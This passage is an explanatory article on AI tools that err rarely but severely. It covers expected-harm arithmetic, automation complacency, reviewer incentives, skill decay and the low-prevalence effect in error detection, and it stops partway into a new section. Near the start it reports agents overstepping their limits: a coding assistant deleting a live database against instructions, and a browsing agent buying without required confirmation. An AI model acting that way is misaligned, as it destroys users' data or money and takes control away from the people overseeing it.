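# AI tools that fail rarely but severely: how users, professions and regulators respond

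## What counts as a rare but severe error

Some AI tools produce correct output almost every time, but one of their rare mistakes can kill a patient or destroy a company's data. Most workplaces rely on a person to catch such mistakes by checking the output, but people tend to check less closely after seeing a thousand good outputs in a row. Engineers and psychologists first met this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial plants. It has since arrived in hospitals, law firms and software companies, along with agents and large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents are LLM-based systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as editing files or issuing refunds.

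Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list some recent failures of agents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although it had been instructed not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. The developers of both systems had judged them capable beforehand.

### Frequency, severity and visibility

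How often a tool errs, how much harm one error does, and whether the error is noticeable are separate matters, though "reliability" often covers all three. For example, an LLM that writes code will sometimes recommend installing a package (ready-made software from a public registry) that does not exist. The same mistake, made at the same rate, can do little harm or a lot. Usually the installation stops with an error message and the programmer loses a minute. But if an attacker has guessed the invented name and registered it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine.

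Rabanser and colleagues' main complaint about current tests of agents is that a single accuracy score cannot show that difference. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the breaches are, then multiply the two to get a figure for risk. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% look fairly good.

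Their severity scale, though, counts a minor breach as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, and real losses vary far more than that. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, using a scale on which "substantial" financial harm runs from $1 million to $100 million and "catastrophic" harm starts above $100 billion. Most of the errors that worry a hospital or a law firm belong at the low end of that scale or below it, but they are still severe for the people they affect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also note that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. Severity therefore depends on the use as much as on the tool, so a developer who sells one model to both a game studio and a pharmacy cannot give a single severity rating that fits both.

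### Expected harm, checked and unchecked

Four quantities are enough to describe the situation. Let p, the error probability, be the chance that one output is wrong. Let L, the loss, be the damage that one wrong output does if nobody catches it. Let q, the catch probability, be the chance that a person who checks a wrong output notices the error, and let c, the checking cost, be the time or money that one check takes. Then

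- expected harm per unchecked output = pL
- expected harm per checked output = p(1 − q)L

and the check itself costs c on top. The first line is ordinary risk management. ISO 31000, the international standard on the subject, advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, as Saeri and colleagues note. The second line adds the checker, who removes a share q of the harm.

Suppose one tool gets a fifth of its outputs wrong, and each error costs $1,000, while another gets one output in a thousand wrong, and each error costs $200,000. The expected loss per output, pL, is $200 for both, or $40 if a checker catches 80% of errors. The tools are equally dangerous by this measure, but someone who worked with them would be unlikely to see them that way. At ten outputs a day, the first makes about two errors daily, and the second makes one every hundred working days on average.

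Two hundred losses of $1,000 and one loss of $200,000 count the same in an expected value, but a small firm may survive only the former. The formula for a checked output also assumes that the check comes before the damage. If an agent has already deleted the database, q is irrelevant, however good the reviewer is. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who approves each step, and still be unfit to run unattended.

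The largest omission is that q, the chance that someone catches an error, probably falls as errors become rarer, because people check less often and less carefully. A tool with a lower error rate, p, might therefore do more harm in total.

### How often current tools err

In many uses of AI in 2026, errors are still too common to count as rare. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers 6,000 expert-level factual questions. The best accuracy on its results page is 67%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Not all of the other 33% are errors, because models can decline to answer. But the same model scores 43 on an index that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. If that index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which is often enough that anyone who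 worked with such questions for a week would notice it makes mistakes.

The page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as p. A hallucination is false content that a model makes up. Artificial Analysis define the rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. A model that can answer few questions correctly but declines nearly all the others can therefore have a much lower rate than one that answers most questions correctly but guesses at the rest.

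Invented software packages are rarer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages each model named did not exist, based on five models and about 40,000 generated answers per model. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate did not improve in two years. The five models are not the strongest now on sale, and newer ones may do better.

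On other tasks, errors are already scarce. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests models on conversations about stroke care in Japanese. In its October 2025 round, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and one critical mistake. In June 2026, four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, produced no hallucinations or critical mistakes. Their p may still be above zero, because a test of limited length can easily miss an error that occurs once in several thousand conversations. But a clinician could use such a tool for a long time before seeing it fail, unlike someone who asks a model obscure factual questions. Rare, severe errors are a problem for particular tools on particular tasks, and the number of those tasks is growing.

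### Errors that give no warning

A silent error looks like a correct output. An intermittent error appears on some uses and not others, with no pattern the user can see. LLM errors are often both, and Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why the usual precautions don't work well against them. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and their mistakes cluster (someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too) and increase with fatigue. People also often admit when they don't know something. Institutions have built their safeguards around these regularities, which is why casinos rotate their dealers and surgical teams count instruments. According to Schneier and Sanders, LLM mistakes can occur almost anywhere and are worded as confidently as correct answers.

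This essay by two security writers contains no measurements of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Results from Rabanser and colleagues support its claim about intermittency. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. If s is the share of runs in which a model solves a task, their consistency score for that task is (2s − 1)². A model scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Scores were low for all models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seeing an agent do a job correctly is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the agent will do the same job correctly next time.

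The remark about confidence needs softening, because when Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to rate their own confidence, recent models' ratings matched their actual success rates noticeably better than earlier models' did. A checker, however, needs ratings that are lower on the tasks the agent got wrong. Agents have generally become better at this on a customer-service test, but not noticeably on a test of open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models do worse. Artificial Analysis find that a model's performance varies by subject, so errors cluster somewhat rather than falling anywhere, but the clustering is too coarse to show which answer to distrust.

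The most cited estimate of the share of AI failures that pass without an overt sign is 78%, from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof both work at the company Bigspin AI, and Potts also works at Stanford University. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 168,563 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 for signs of trouble, and the two researchers checked 100 transcripts each. The model marked 29,640 conversations as failing to meet the user's goal. Of these, 6,582 contained an overt sign of failure, such as a complaint or a correction, and the other 23,058 (78%) did not. In a revised version of the study, which used about 100,000 conversations and a stronger model to label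 them, the figure was 79%.

"Invisible" means that the user wrote nothing to show a problem. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure how many errors users miss, and it would be a mistake to substitute 0.78 for 1 − q. Nearly two thirds of the conversations have only one question and one answer, and if the user saw at once that the answer was useless and closed the window, the failure counts as invisible. In conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 54.7%. Many of the failures are also harmless, such as an answer that strays from the request. The figure is most useful to a company that monitors its product by counting complaints, since it would learn of about a fifth of the failures.

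Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% of answers to under 10%, and the great majority were still invisible. The second result is less informative than the first, because no user was present to object. Their point about volume is stronger. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a 1% failure rate would mean 26 million failures a day.

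Visibility also depends on the user. In a companion study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted users by how skillfully they worked with the chatbot. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled had failures in 64%, of which 22.1% were invisible. So about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations contained an invisible failure, compared with 14% for the most skilled, who were also attempting harder tasks. Some of this is circular, since pushing back against the chatbot makes failures visible and is also part of what earned users the label of skilled, but the users who saw fewer errors still had more reason to worry.

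### The person who is supposed to notice

Researchers have several terms for the mistakes people make when they rely on automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against contrary evidence, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Automation complacency is the failure to monitor a system closely enough when it has worked well so far. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. These conditions are common in offices and hospital wards.

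Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and a lawyer who distrusts a tool may still paste in its output at five minutes to midnight. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the tool's actual reliability. (The calibration of a model, by contrast, is the match between its stated confidence and its success rate.)

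*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants with some examples from the flight deck, is the classic account of why this is hard to fix. A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator must therefore still make the rare and difficult interventions, but no longer does the routine work that used to be practice for them. Manual skill decays without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. A takeover also demands more skill than normal operation did, since it usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation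 would not have.

Monitoring the machine is no easier. Citing earlier laboratory studies, Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is also difficult in principle, because the operator must judge the decisions of a machine that the company installed to make better decisions than the operator.

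In the terms used above, automation lowers p, but it also lowers q by reducing people's attention and skill. It can raise c as well, when the machine reaches its results by a method the checker cannot follow. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to LLMs. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, for example, while someone reviewing a drafted contract has hours. But the loss of practice applies well, as does the paper's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge was thinking of controllers that compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is out of control, but fluent, well-formatted text hides a wrong answer just as thoroughly.

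If a machine's failures cannot be made obvious, someone has to stay good at noticing them, and that costs money. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

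## When a more reliable tool does more harm

Training people to catch rare errors costs money, and so does every check they make. Because of that second cost, a better tool can do more harm even if nobody is lazy or careless. One check costs c and prevents pqL of harm on average. Someone who bears the whole loss and wants to keep total costs down will therefore check only if

pqL > c

or, equivalently, only if p is above c/(qL). Once a tool has improved past this threshold, checking no longer pays, so the user stops. Before, a share 1 − q of the errors got through. Now all of them do.

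### A worked example

Suppose an uncaught error costs $10,000, and a check costs $90 and catches 90% of errors. Checking then saves money only if more than 1% of the tool's outputs contain an error. If the user bears only a tenth of the loss, checking saves the user money only if the error rate is above 10%.

| Share of the loss the user bears | p | Does the user check? | Expected harm per output | Harm plus cost of checking |
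|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1% | Yes | $11 | $101 |
| All | 0.9% | No | $90 | $90 |
| All | 0.11% | No | $11 | $11 |
| A tenth | 11% | Yes | $110 | $200 |
| A tenth | 9% | No | $900 | $900 |
| A tenth | 2% | No | $200 | $200 |

For a user who bears the whole loss, cutting the failure rate from 1.1% to 0.9% makes the expected harm about eight times as large, up from $11. The expected harm falls below $11 only when the failure rate is under 0.11%, a tenth of the original rate.

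The total cost falls, however, because the user saves $90 of checking and takes on only $79 of extra harm. It would fall with other figures too, because the user picks the cheaper of two options, pL without a check or p(1 − q)L + c with one, and both get cheaper as p falls. A rule that forced this user to check at 0.9% would cut the harm from $90 to $9 but raise the total to $99. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) reaches a similar result with simulations, in which a person and a machine together can do worse than either alone if the gain in performance doesn't cover the added cost.

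For a user who knows p and bears all of L, the more reliable tool may do more harm and still be the better choice. That trade is acceptable if the harm is lost money, but less so if it is a missed tumor, because the clinic saves the $90 and the patient bears the harm.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people relax in this way even when they know how good the tool is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. They were randomly assigned recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and they knew which kind they had. They judged the candidates' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could compare with real test scores. Recruiters with worse AI were more accurate than those with better AI, spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to simply pick the candidate the AI recommended. The effect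 came from the more experienced recruiters.

In Dell'Acqua's accompanying model, people decide perfectly when the AI's signal is worthless, because they always do the work themselves, and when it is perfect. They are less accurate in between. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this U shape depends on the simplifying assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that effort falls as reliability rises, but weaker evidence about rare, severe errors, because misjudging a job applicant is a fairly mild mistake.

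### The general condition

People may also miss more errors because of boredom or lost skill, and the same calculation applies. Let m be the share of errors that nobody catches, which is 1 − q if someone checks every output and 1 if nobody checks any. Expected harm per output is then pmL. When p falls, harm rises only if the product of m and the loss per error, L, rises by a larger factor than p falls. Between the first two rows of the table, p falls by a factor of 1.2 while m rises by a factor of 10.

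This condition is stricter than it may look, because m cannot exceed 1. If reviewers now miss 10% of errors, m can rise at most tenfold, so a tool that makes less than a tenth as many errors must do less harm unless each error has become more harmful. If reviewers already miss half of the errors, more than halving the error rate is enough to reduce harm, with the same exception. The paradox is therefore most dangerous where checking currently works well, because m has more room to rise.

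The loss per error has no fixed limit. People tend to give a tool that has worked well more important work, and they may also remove the backup that would limit the damage. An agent that used to draft refunds for approval might now issue them. Total harm also depends on how often the tool is used, so a firm that uses a better tool ten times as often could see more total harm even if the harm per output has fallen.

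### When someone else bears the loss

Many people who check AI output are employees, who bear only a small part of the loss if they miss something. In the lower half of the table, the user bears a tenth of the loss and so stops checking once p falls to 10%. At p = 9%, the total cost to everyone is $900 per output, compared with $180 if the user checked. Unlike in the first case, the total cost rises as the tool improves, from $200 at 11% to $900 at 9%, and doesn't return to $200 until p is 2%. When p is between 1% and 10%, a check is worth its cost to everyone taken together but not to the user who would make it.

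Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, analyze a fuller version of this problem, in which workers also decide whether to use the AI at all. A worker gains from a success and loses from a failure, and both the work and the checking take effort. The employer has more at stake. In the paper's default figures, for example, the employer's loss from a failure is twice the worker's. Depending on their abilities, workers do everything by hand, hand everything to the AI and check it, or hand everything over unchecked. They don't mix these approaches, because if handing over one task is better for the worker than doing it by hand, so is handing over the next one. A very small improvement in the AI can therefore make a worker switch from one approach to another.

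Suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and is bad at checking. The worker's effort in doing a task by hand counts as −2, on a scale where a success counts as +8 and a failure as −6. With the paper's default figures for everything else, this worker does every task by hand if the AI is right 60% of the time. At 61%, the worker is slightly better off handing everything over without checking. The success rate then drops from 75% to 61%, and the employer's payoff drops from 6.9 to about 3.9. The employer's payoff doesn't recover until the AI is right about 73% of the time.

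Errors are not rare in this example, but it shows that the effect can occur without bias or misinformation, since the worker knows exactly how good the AI is. The effect does require the employer and the worker to have different stakes. Huang and colleagues show that if both have the same gains, losses and effort costs, access to AI never makes the employer worse off. They also find that workers who are good at checking often become more valuable with AI, so the same tool can improve one employee's work and degrade a colleague's.

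### When the user misjudges the tool

Users who bear the whole loss can still check too little if they think the tool is more reliable than it is. The decision to check depends only on the user's estimate of p multiplied by the loss the user bears, so a user who believes that p is a tenth of its true value behaves exactly like one who bears a tenth of the loss. The lower half of the table therefore also describes someone who bears the whole loss and believes that a tool with a 9% error rate has a rate of 0.9%. The two problems also compound, so an employee who bears a tenth of the loss and underestimates p by a factor of five will behave like someone who bears a fiftieth and estimates p correctly.

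In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study misjudgment with a model of a worker with a fixed number of hours. The worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α measures how well scale translates into success on the task. If the AI fails, the review rescues the project with probability 1 − e^(−t). A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

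Qi and Wang prove that if the worker knows α, a larger AI never reduces the expected number of successful projects. The worker shortens each review by the right amount and starts more projects. If the worker underestimates α, improvement still helps, though more slowly. A better AI can lead to worse results only if the worker overestimates α by more than a certain factor, which depends on the setup time.

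Suppose setup takes one hour and the worker thinks α is three times its true value. Without AI, the worker completes about 32 successful projects in 100 hours. With an AI that succeeds on 9.5% of projects, the worker believes it succeeds on 26%, spends less time reviewing, and still completes about 32. With a better AI that succeeds on 21% of projects, the worker believes it succeeds on half, stops reviewing, and completes only 21. A worker who knew this AI's true success rate would have reviewed each project for about 48 minutes and completed 36.

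In this model, even a well-informed worker would stop reviewing an AI that fails half the time, because a failed project earns nothing and does no damage, so starting another one is often a better use of an hour. If a failure cost $10,000, the same worker would keep reviewing for much longer, so the model's exact thresholds don't apply to severe errors.

The difference between overestimating and underestimating the tool does carry over to the checking example, however. Users who underestimate the tool keep checking for too long, but their total cost still falls with every improvement. For users who overestimate it, total cost jumps when they stop checking. Even a slight overestimate causes a small jump, because a check is all or nothing, whereas Qi and Wang's worker can cut back gradually.

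Experience may not correct the mistake because, as Qi and Wang point out, one model performs very differently on different tasks, and new versions often arrive before people have learned how good the old ones were. They also find that a firm that pays for each use of the AI wants more review than even a well-informed worker would choose. Workers who trust the AI slightly too little can therefore raise profits, and a firm that rewards its staff for heavy AI use may be reducing its own.

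### Paying for vigilance

If reviewers have too little at stake, their employer could pay them a bonus R for every output that turns out to be correct. Checking raises the chance of a correct output by pq, so a reviewer will check only if pqR > c. If a check costs $90 and catches 90% of errors, R has to exceed $1,000 when p is 10%, $10,000 when p is 1% and $100,000 when p is 0.1%. The employer would also owe this bonus on almost every output, including those the reviewer never checked, because nearly all are correct anyway.

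Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best outcome, firms may limit or delay their use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

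In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove two theorems about whether a better-designed bonus could avoid the problem. They assume that the reviewer knows p, that the firm cannot see the reviewer's effort, and that pay depends only on which outputs turn out to be correct. The first theorem covers pay that is linear in the number of correct outputs, as in the example above, and a reviewer who cares only about average pay. To sustain a given level of effort, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this.

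The second theorem covers any scheme in which pay never falls when more outputs are correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy, and comparisons with other reviewers. The minimum then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, at least for a reviewer who cares only about average pay. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The minimum still grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no scheme of this kind can sustain effort at a bounded cost.

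These results depend on assumptions that a firm might be able to change, such as that pay cannot be negative. If the firm could fine the reviewer for each missed error, a careful reviewer in the example would pay an average of only about $10 in fines per output, whatever p is. But when p is 0.1%, the fine for a single missed error would have to be $100,000, which few employees could pay. The paradox arises partly because reviewers have much less to lose than the firm does.

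Yin and colleagues also hold the number of outputs fixed as p falls. A firm can make checking worthwhile with a much smaller bonus per output if it pays for longer error-free runs as errors become rarer. Suppose p is 0.1% and the reviewer receives a bonus only if a batch of 1,000 outputs contains no errors. A reviewer who doesn't check has a 37% chance of getting it, and one who catches 90% of errors has a 90% chance. A bonus of about $168,000 would be enough to make checking worthwhile, which is $168 per output instead of $100,000. But the firm would have to learn of every error that slipped through, which is difficult when errors are silent. A careful reviewer would also lose the whole bonus about one time in ten despite checking all 1,000 outputs, and would probably want extra pay for that risk.

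Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors, called sentinel items, so that reviewers have something to find no matter how rare real errors are.

Experiments suggest that incentives matter but have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people over-rely on AI largely because they aren't rewarded for the effort of checking or overriding it. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved how well people and AI performed together. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks, and sometimes led people to rely less on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

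### Keeping a skill that people rarely use

So far, q has been fixed, and the reviewer can achieve it whenever the effort is worthwhile. But as Bainbridge argued, people lose skills they don't practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this with a firm that decides how much work to route through a person whose output is worse than the AI's. Involving the person lowers output today but maintains a skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

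Let h be the share of the work that goes through the person, and π the probability that the AI fails. Skill grows at a rate proportional to φhπ, where φ is the speed of learning, because people learn from the failures they deal with. It erodes at a rate proportional to γ(1 − h), where γ is the speed of forgetting, because the AI does the rest. (Both rates also contain the same further factors, which cancel.) Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which requires

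h = γ/(φπ + γ)

As π falls, h rises toward 1. The more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of the work a person has to take part in to stay capable of replacing the AI.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, puts illustrative values into this formula. A person has to be involved in 75% of the work in software development, where the failure rate is set at 30%, and in 92% of the work in radiology, where it is set at 10%. If the radiology failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 99%. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says the speeds of learning and forgetting are rough placements, not estimates, so only the direction of the result is worth relying on.

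Whether a more reliable tool does more harm also depends on how people learn. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, Bauer's figure for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If it teaches just as much, the required share no longer depends on the failure rate. Bauer thinks people learn little from checking correct outputs, because wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead inexperienced radiologists. That is evidence that checking doesn't always work, but it doesn't measure how much people learn from checking.

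Meanwhile, the firm has less reason to pay for the practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, a skilled person is useful to the firm only when the AI fails, so the return on maintaining the skill shrinks as failures become rarer. A profit-maximizing firm therefore involves people less just when they need more involvement to stay competent. Competition for staff can counteract this if people prefer jobs in which they learn, because a firm may then keep them involved to attract them. Such a firm may involve its most skilled workers most, whereas a firm whose workers cannot leave would involve its least skilled workers most.

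The model covers only obvious failures, in which the AI is unavailable or unusable and the person takes over, so it is little help in predicting whether someone will notice a silent error. In the general condition, lost skill raises the loss per failure because the person is a worse replacement for the AI. In this model, that increase has a limit. If the person can handle 80% of the work that the AI drops, 20% goes undone. Complete loss of skill would raise this to 100%, five times as much, so an AI that fails less than a fifth as often would still leave less work undone overall.

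Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that either skill loss or unreliability alone can cause more AI assistance to lower productivity. In their model, workers can also split over time into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The weak version of the argument, that a more reliable tool can do more direct harm, holds even for sensible users who bear every loss themselves. The strong version, that it can leave everyone taken together worse off, holds only if the people who decide whether to check also overestimate the tool, leave much of the loss to others, or are paid too little for staying alert. An employee who reviews AI output typically has all three problems to some degree. Rare errors make overestimation worse because it takes a long time to learn a small error probability from experience.

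The argument no longer holds if the tool improves enough. In the worked example, the harm stays above its earlier level until the error probability p has fallen about tenfold, which takes a little over three years if p halves every year. A better tool can therefore be more dangerous for a while and safer afterward, provided that people don't respond to its success by giving it tasks where mistakes do more harm. But a hospital that has to decide this year has little reason to stop checking now just because the tool will probably be safe in three years.

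The argument that a more reliable tool does more harm also fails if users can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. Suppose the tool with a 0.9% error rate makes all of its mistakes in an identifiable 5% of its outputs. The error rate in that group is 18%, so checking is worthwhile only for those outputs. The average cost per output is then $13.50 ($4.50 for checking and $9 of harm), compared with $90 if nobody checks. This is why Bastani and Cachon, in Knowledge at Wharton's summary, recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.

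*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides evidence for such a division of labor. People in the study made less effort when the AI was confident, which resembles the first step of the paradox. Yet the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. This policy relies on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, but Rabanser and colleagues' tests suggest that on open-ended research tasks, agents' confidence is still a poor guide to whether they are right. If the AI made an error with full confidence, nobody would be assigned to check it.

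## Why people miss errors that seldom come

Even someone who checks every output may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it mostly with visual search, in which a person looks through a long series of images and decides whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

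Some of these misses are slips of the finger, because people who have pressed the "nothing there" key many times in a row tend to press it again before thinking. But Kunar notes that people still miss rare targets more often than common ones when researchers remove such slips. This is partly because people stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies have found that when targets are rare, people make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target. They also seem to want more evidence before they say a target is there.

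### The same cancers, rare and common

Mistakes by laboratory volunteers harm no patients, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and only one radiologist read each. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

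The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the test session. In that session, seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed a real patient was at risk. That is reasonable, although in the laboratory, knowing it was a test may have made them more willing to report a doubtful spot. A comparison that varies only prevalence is hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody has time to read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory.

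### Seeing less or demanding more

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates how well people can see a target from how readily they report one. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and F the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports. Then

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who merely becomes more cautious reports fewer targets but also raises fewer false alarms. The criterion rises and sensitivity stays where it was.

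*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials, mostly 2% to 5%) to one in which about half of the trials had a target. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.37) includes zero. On average, people can tell a rare target from a harmless item about as well as they can a common one, but they need more evidence before reporting a rare one. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices.

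The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find little or no effect. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They still expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction. But few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, where many AI tools' error rates would lie.

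A stricter criterion may not fully explain the results from the breast-screening clinic. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion there, the formulas above imply that a rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have come with a fall in false positives from 27% to about 10%. False positives fell only to 20%. Fifty healthy cases are too few to be sure, but sensitivity may also have fallen in the clinic, perhaps because the radiologists ended their searches sooner.

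Being hard to convince is often sensible. Suppose that some sign, such as an odd clause in a contract, is k times as likely to appear in a wrong output as in a correct one. If a false alarm costs A and an uncaught error costs L, reporting the sign is worthwhile only if

k > (1 − p)/p × A/L

Suppose a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm. If half of the outputs are wrong, a warning sign justifies a second look when it is more likely to appear in a wrong output than in a correct one. If one in a hundred is wrong, the sign has to be more than 99 times as likely to appear in a wrong output. But if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the sign only has to be more likely in a wrong output than in a correct one, even at an error rate of 1%. A reviewer who allows for how rare errors are but not for how severe they are will therefore dismiss signs that deserve a second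 look. Radiologists know how harmful a missed cancer is, but those in the clinic still missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare.

### What feedback teaches

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues estimate that such feedback adds about 0.97 standard deviations to the shift, with a wide margin of error (0.08 to 1.86). They argue that when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead begin to count milder cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. In visual search, withholding feedback has weakened or removed the shift toward a stricter criterion but has not reliably reversed it.

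People who review AI output rarely learn right away whether they judged correctly, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much they miss. But people miss more of what is rare even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew in advance what share of each block of pictures was cancerous, and after some practice they got no feedback. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the miss rate fell as the share rose. A reviewer who has only been told that a tool is 99% accurate could likewise become harder to convince that an output is wrong.

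Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three people each independently miss a target 30% of the time, their majority vote misses it 22% of the time. But if each misses it 51.1% of the time, the majority misses it slightly more often. Epping and colleagues found this reversal in the students' answers, where a majority of seven did worse than the average individual. The reversal comes from majority voting, though. If a single objection were enough to stop an output, extra reviewers would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

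The same researchers also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. One image in three was a test item with a known answer, which gave users feedback and counted toward the prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in a fifth of the test items for some users and in half for others, but in a fifth of the unlabeled images for everyone. Users who saw cancerous cells in a fifth of the test items missed roughly 35% to 40% of those in the unlabeled images. Users who saw them in half of the test items missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The feedback seems to have shaped how common users thought cancerous cells were. However, users may simply have been trying to win prizes, since missing cancerous cells loses more points when half of the test items are cancerous.

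Such misses can carry over into AI models trained on people's labels. When users gave yes-or-no answers and a fifth of the test items were cancerous, their combined labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on those labels, and the models missed 24% of the cancerous cells in images they had not seen.

### Watching a machine that works

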